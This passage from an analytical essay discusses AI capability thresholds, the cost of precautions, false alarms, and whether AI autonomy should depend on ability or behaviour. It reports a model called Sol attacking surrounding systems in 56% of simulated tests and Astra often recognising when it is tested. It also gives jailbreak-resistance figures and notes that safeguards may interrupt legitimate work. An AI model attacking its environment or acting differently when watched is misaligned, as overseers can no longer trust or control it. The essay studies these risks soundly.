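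Such rules also delay research and use computing power, and Astra gives some idea of how much. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the company's training and "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August, and the largest planned training run didn't restart until 28 August. The Hugging Face incident caused part of this disruption, so the threshold alone would have caused less.

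The restrictions also affected customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

Whether an early trigger is worth the money depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that precautions cost $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $200 billion disaster. They are worth it if the chance of disaster without them is above 1%. If a model with the dangerous ability would have a 5% chance of causing the disaster, a company should act once it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, rather than wait until this is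 more likely than not.

False alarms also become more likely as a company tests for more abilities. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, three tests will produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time, and 20 tests will 64% of the time. A company that kept raising false alarms would soon struggle to get anyone to listen. OpenAI limits the problem by fully tracking only three categories. A category qualifies only if, among other things, the harm would be severe, new and measurable in advance, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

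Late triggers can also damage credibility, as Wildeford's complaint showed. But a company that stops early may fall behind. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, but its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious reason to apply triggers to every developer, but a much weaker reason to set them late.

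### Ceilings for precautions, floors for autonomy

Using each measure for a different decision could settle the argument. A high ceiling would trigger precautions, and AI would need a high floor to work unsupervised. Coey distinguishes work that needs only one success, as an attack may, from work that a single failure can ruin. That distinction supports both rules, though he doesn't turn it into a policy.

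For System B, this would mean strict protection against misuse now and no unsupervised work that includes task 5. It would also end the pointless quarrel between people who cite B's skill at hacking and people who cite its blunders, since both are good reasons for caution.

The relevant floor for an AI doing a particular job is its weakest performance on the tasks in that job, including the rare ones. An AI that prepares tax returns doesn't need to be good at judging distances in a picture. Coey expects employers to combine tasks into new sequences that AI can do reliably from start to finish. That would allow more unsupervised work without waiting for AI to become human-level at everything.

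Testers would still struggle to prove that an AI's worst-case performance was good enough. KataGo would have passed almost any ordinary test of Go before the ring attack, and an AI that works alone may meet people who are trying to make it fail. OpenAI already applies worst-case scoring to Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one test the attacker gets several attempts, and Astra passes only if it withstands all of them, which is much harder than doing well on average. In a separate test Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time, although OpenAI's other safeguards might still stop the attack.

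The more serious objection is that an AI can be good at a task without being trustworthy. A capable embezzler is more dangerous than an incompetent one, and an AI with no weak skills could do more damage if it pursued goals of its own. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and expects that the first arguments for their safety may rely heavily on what the systems can't do. Those arguments stop working as the systems' weakest skills improve. A rule that granted independence based on ability alone would remove supervision just when people could no longer count on the AI being too weak to do serious harm.

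Whether an AI may work unsupervised therefore has to depend on its behaviour as well as its performance. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but Astra often recognises when it is being tested, and OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

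A company also can't keep the two decisions entirely separate. Sol's abilities combined with its willingness to attack other systems made it dangerous even without an outsider misusing it. Anthropic's sabotage threshold reflects this, because it depends on how much access and trust an AI has and requires only "moderate capacity" to act on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. Supervising an AI like B on task 5 would prevent some mistakes, but the company would also have to restrict what B could access while doing the four tasks it excels at.
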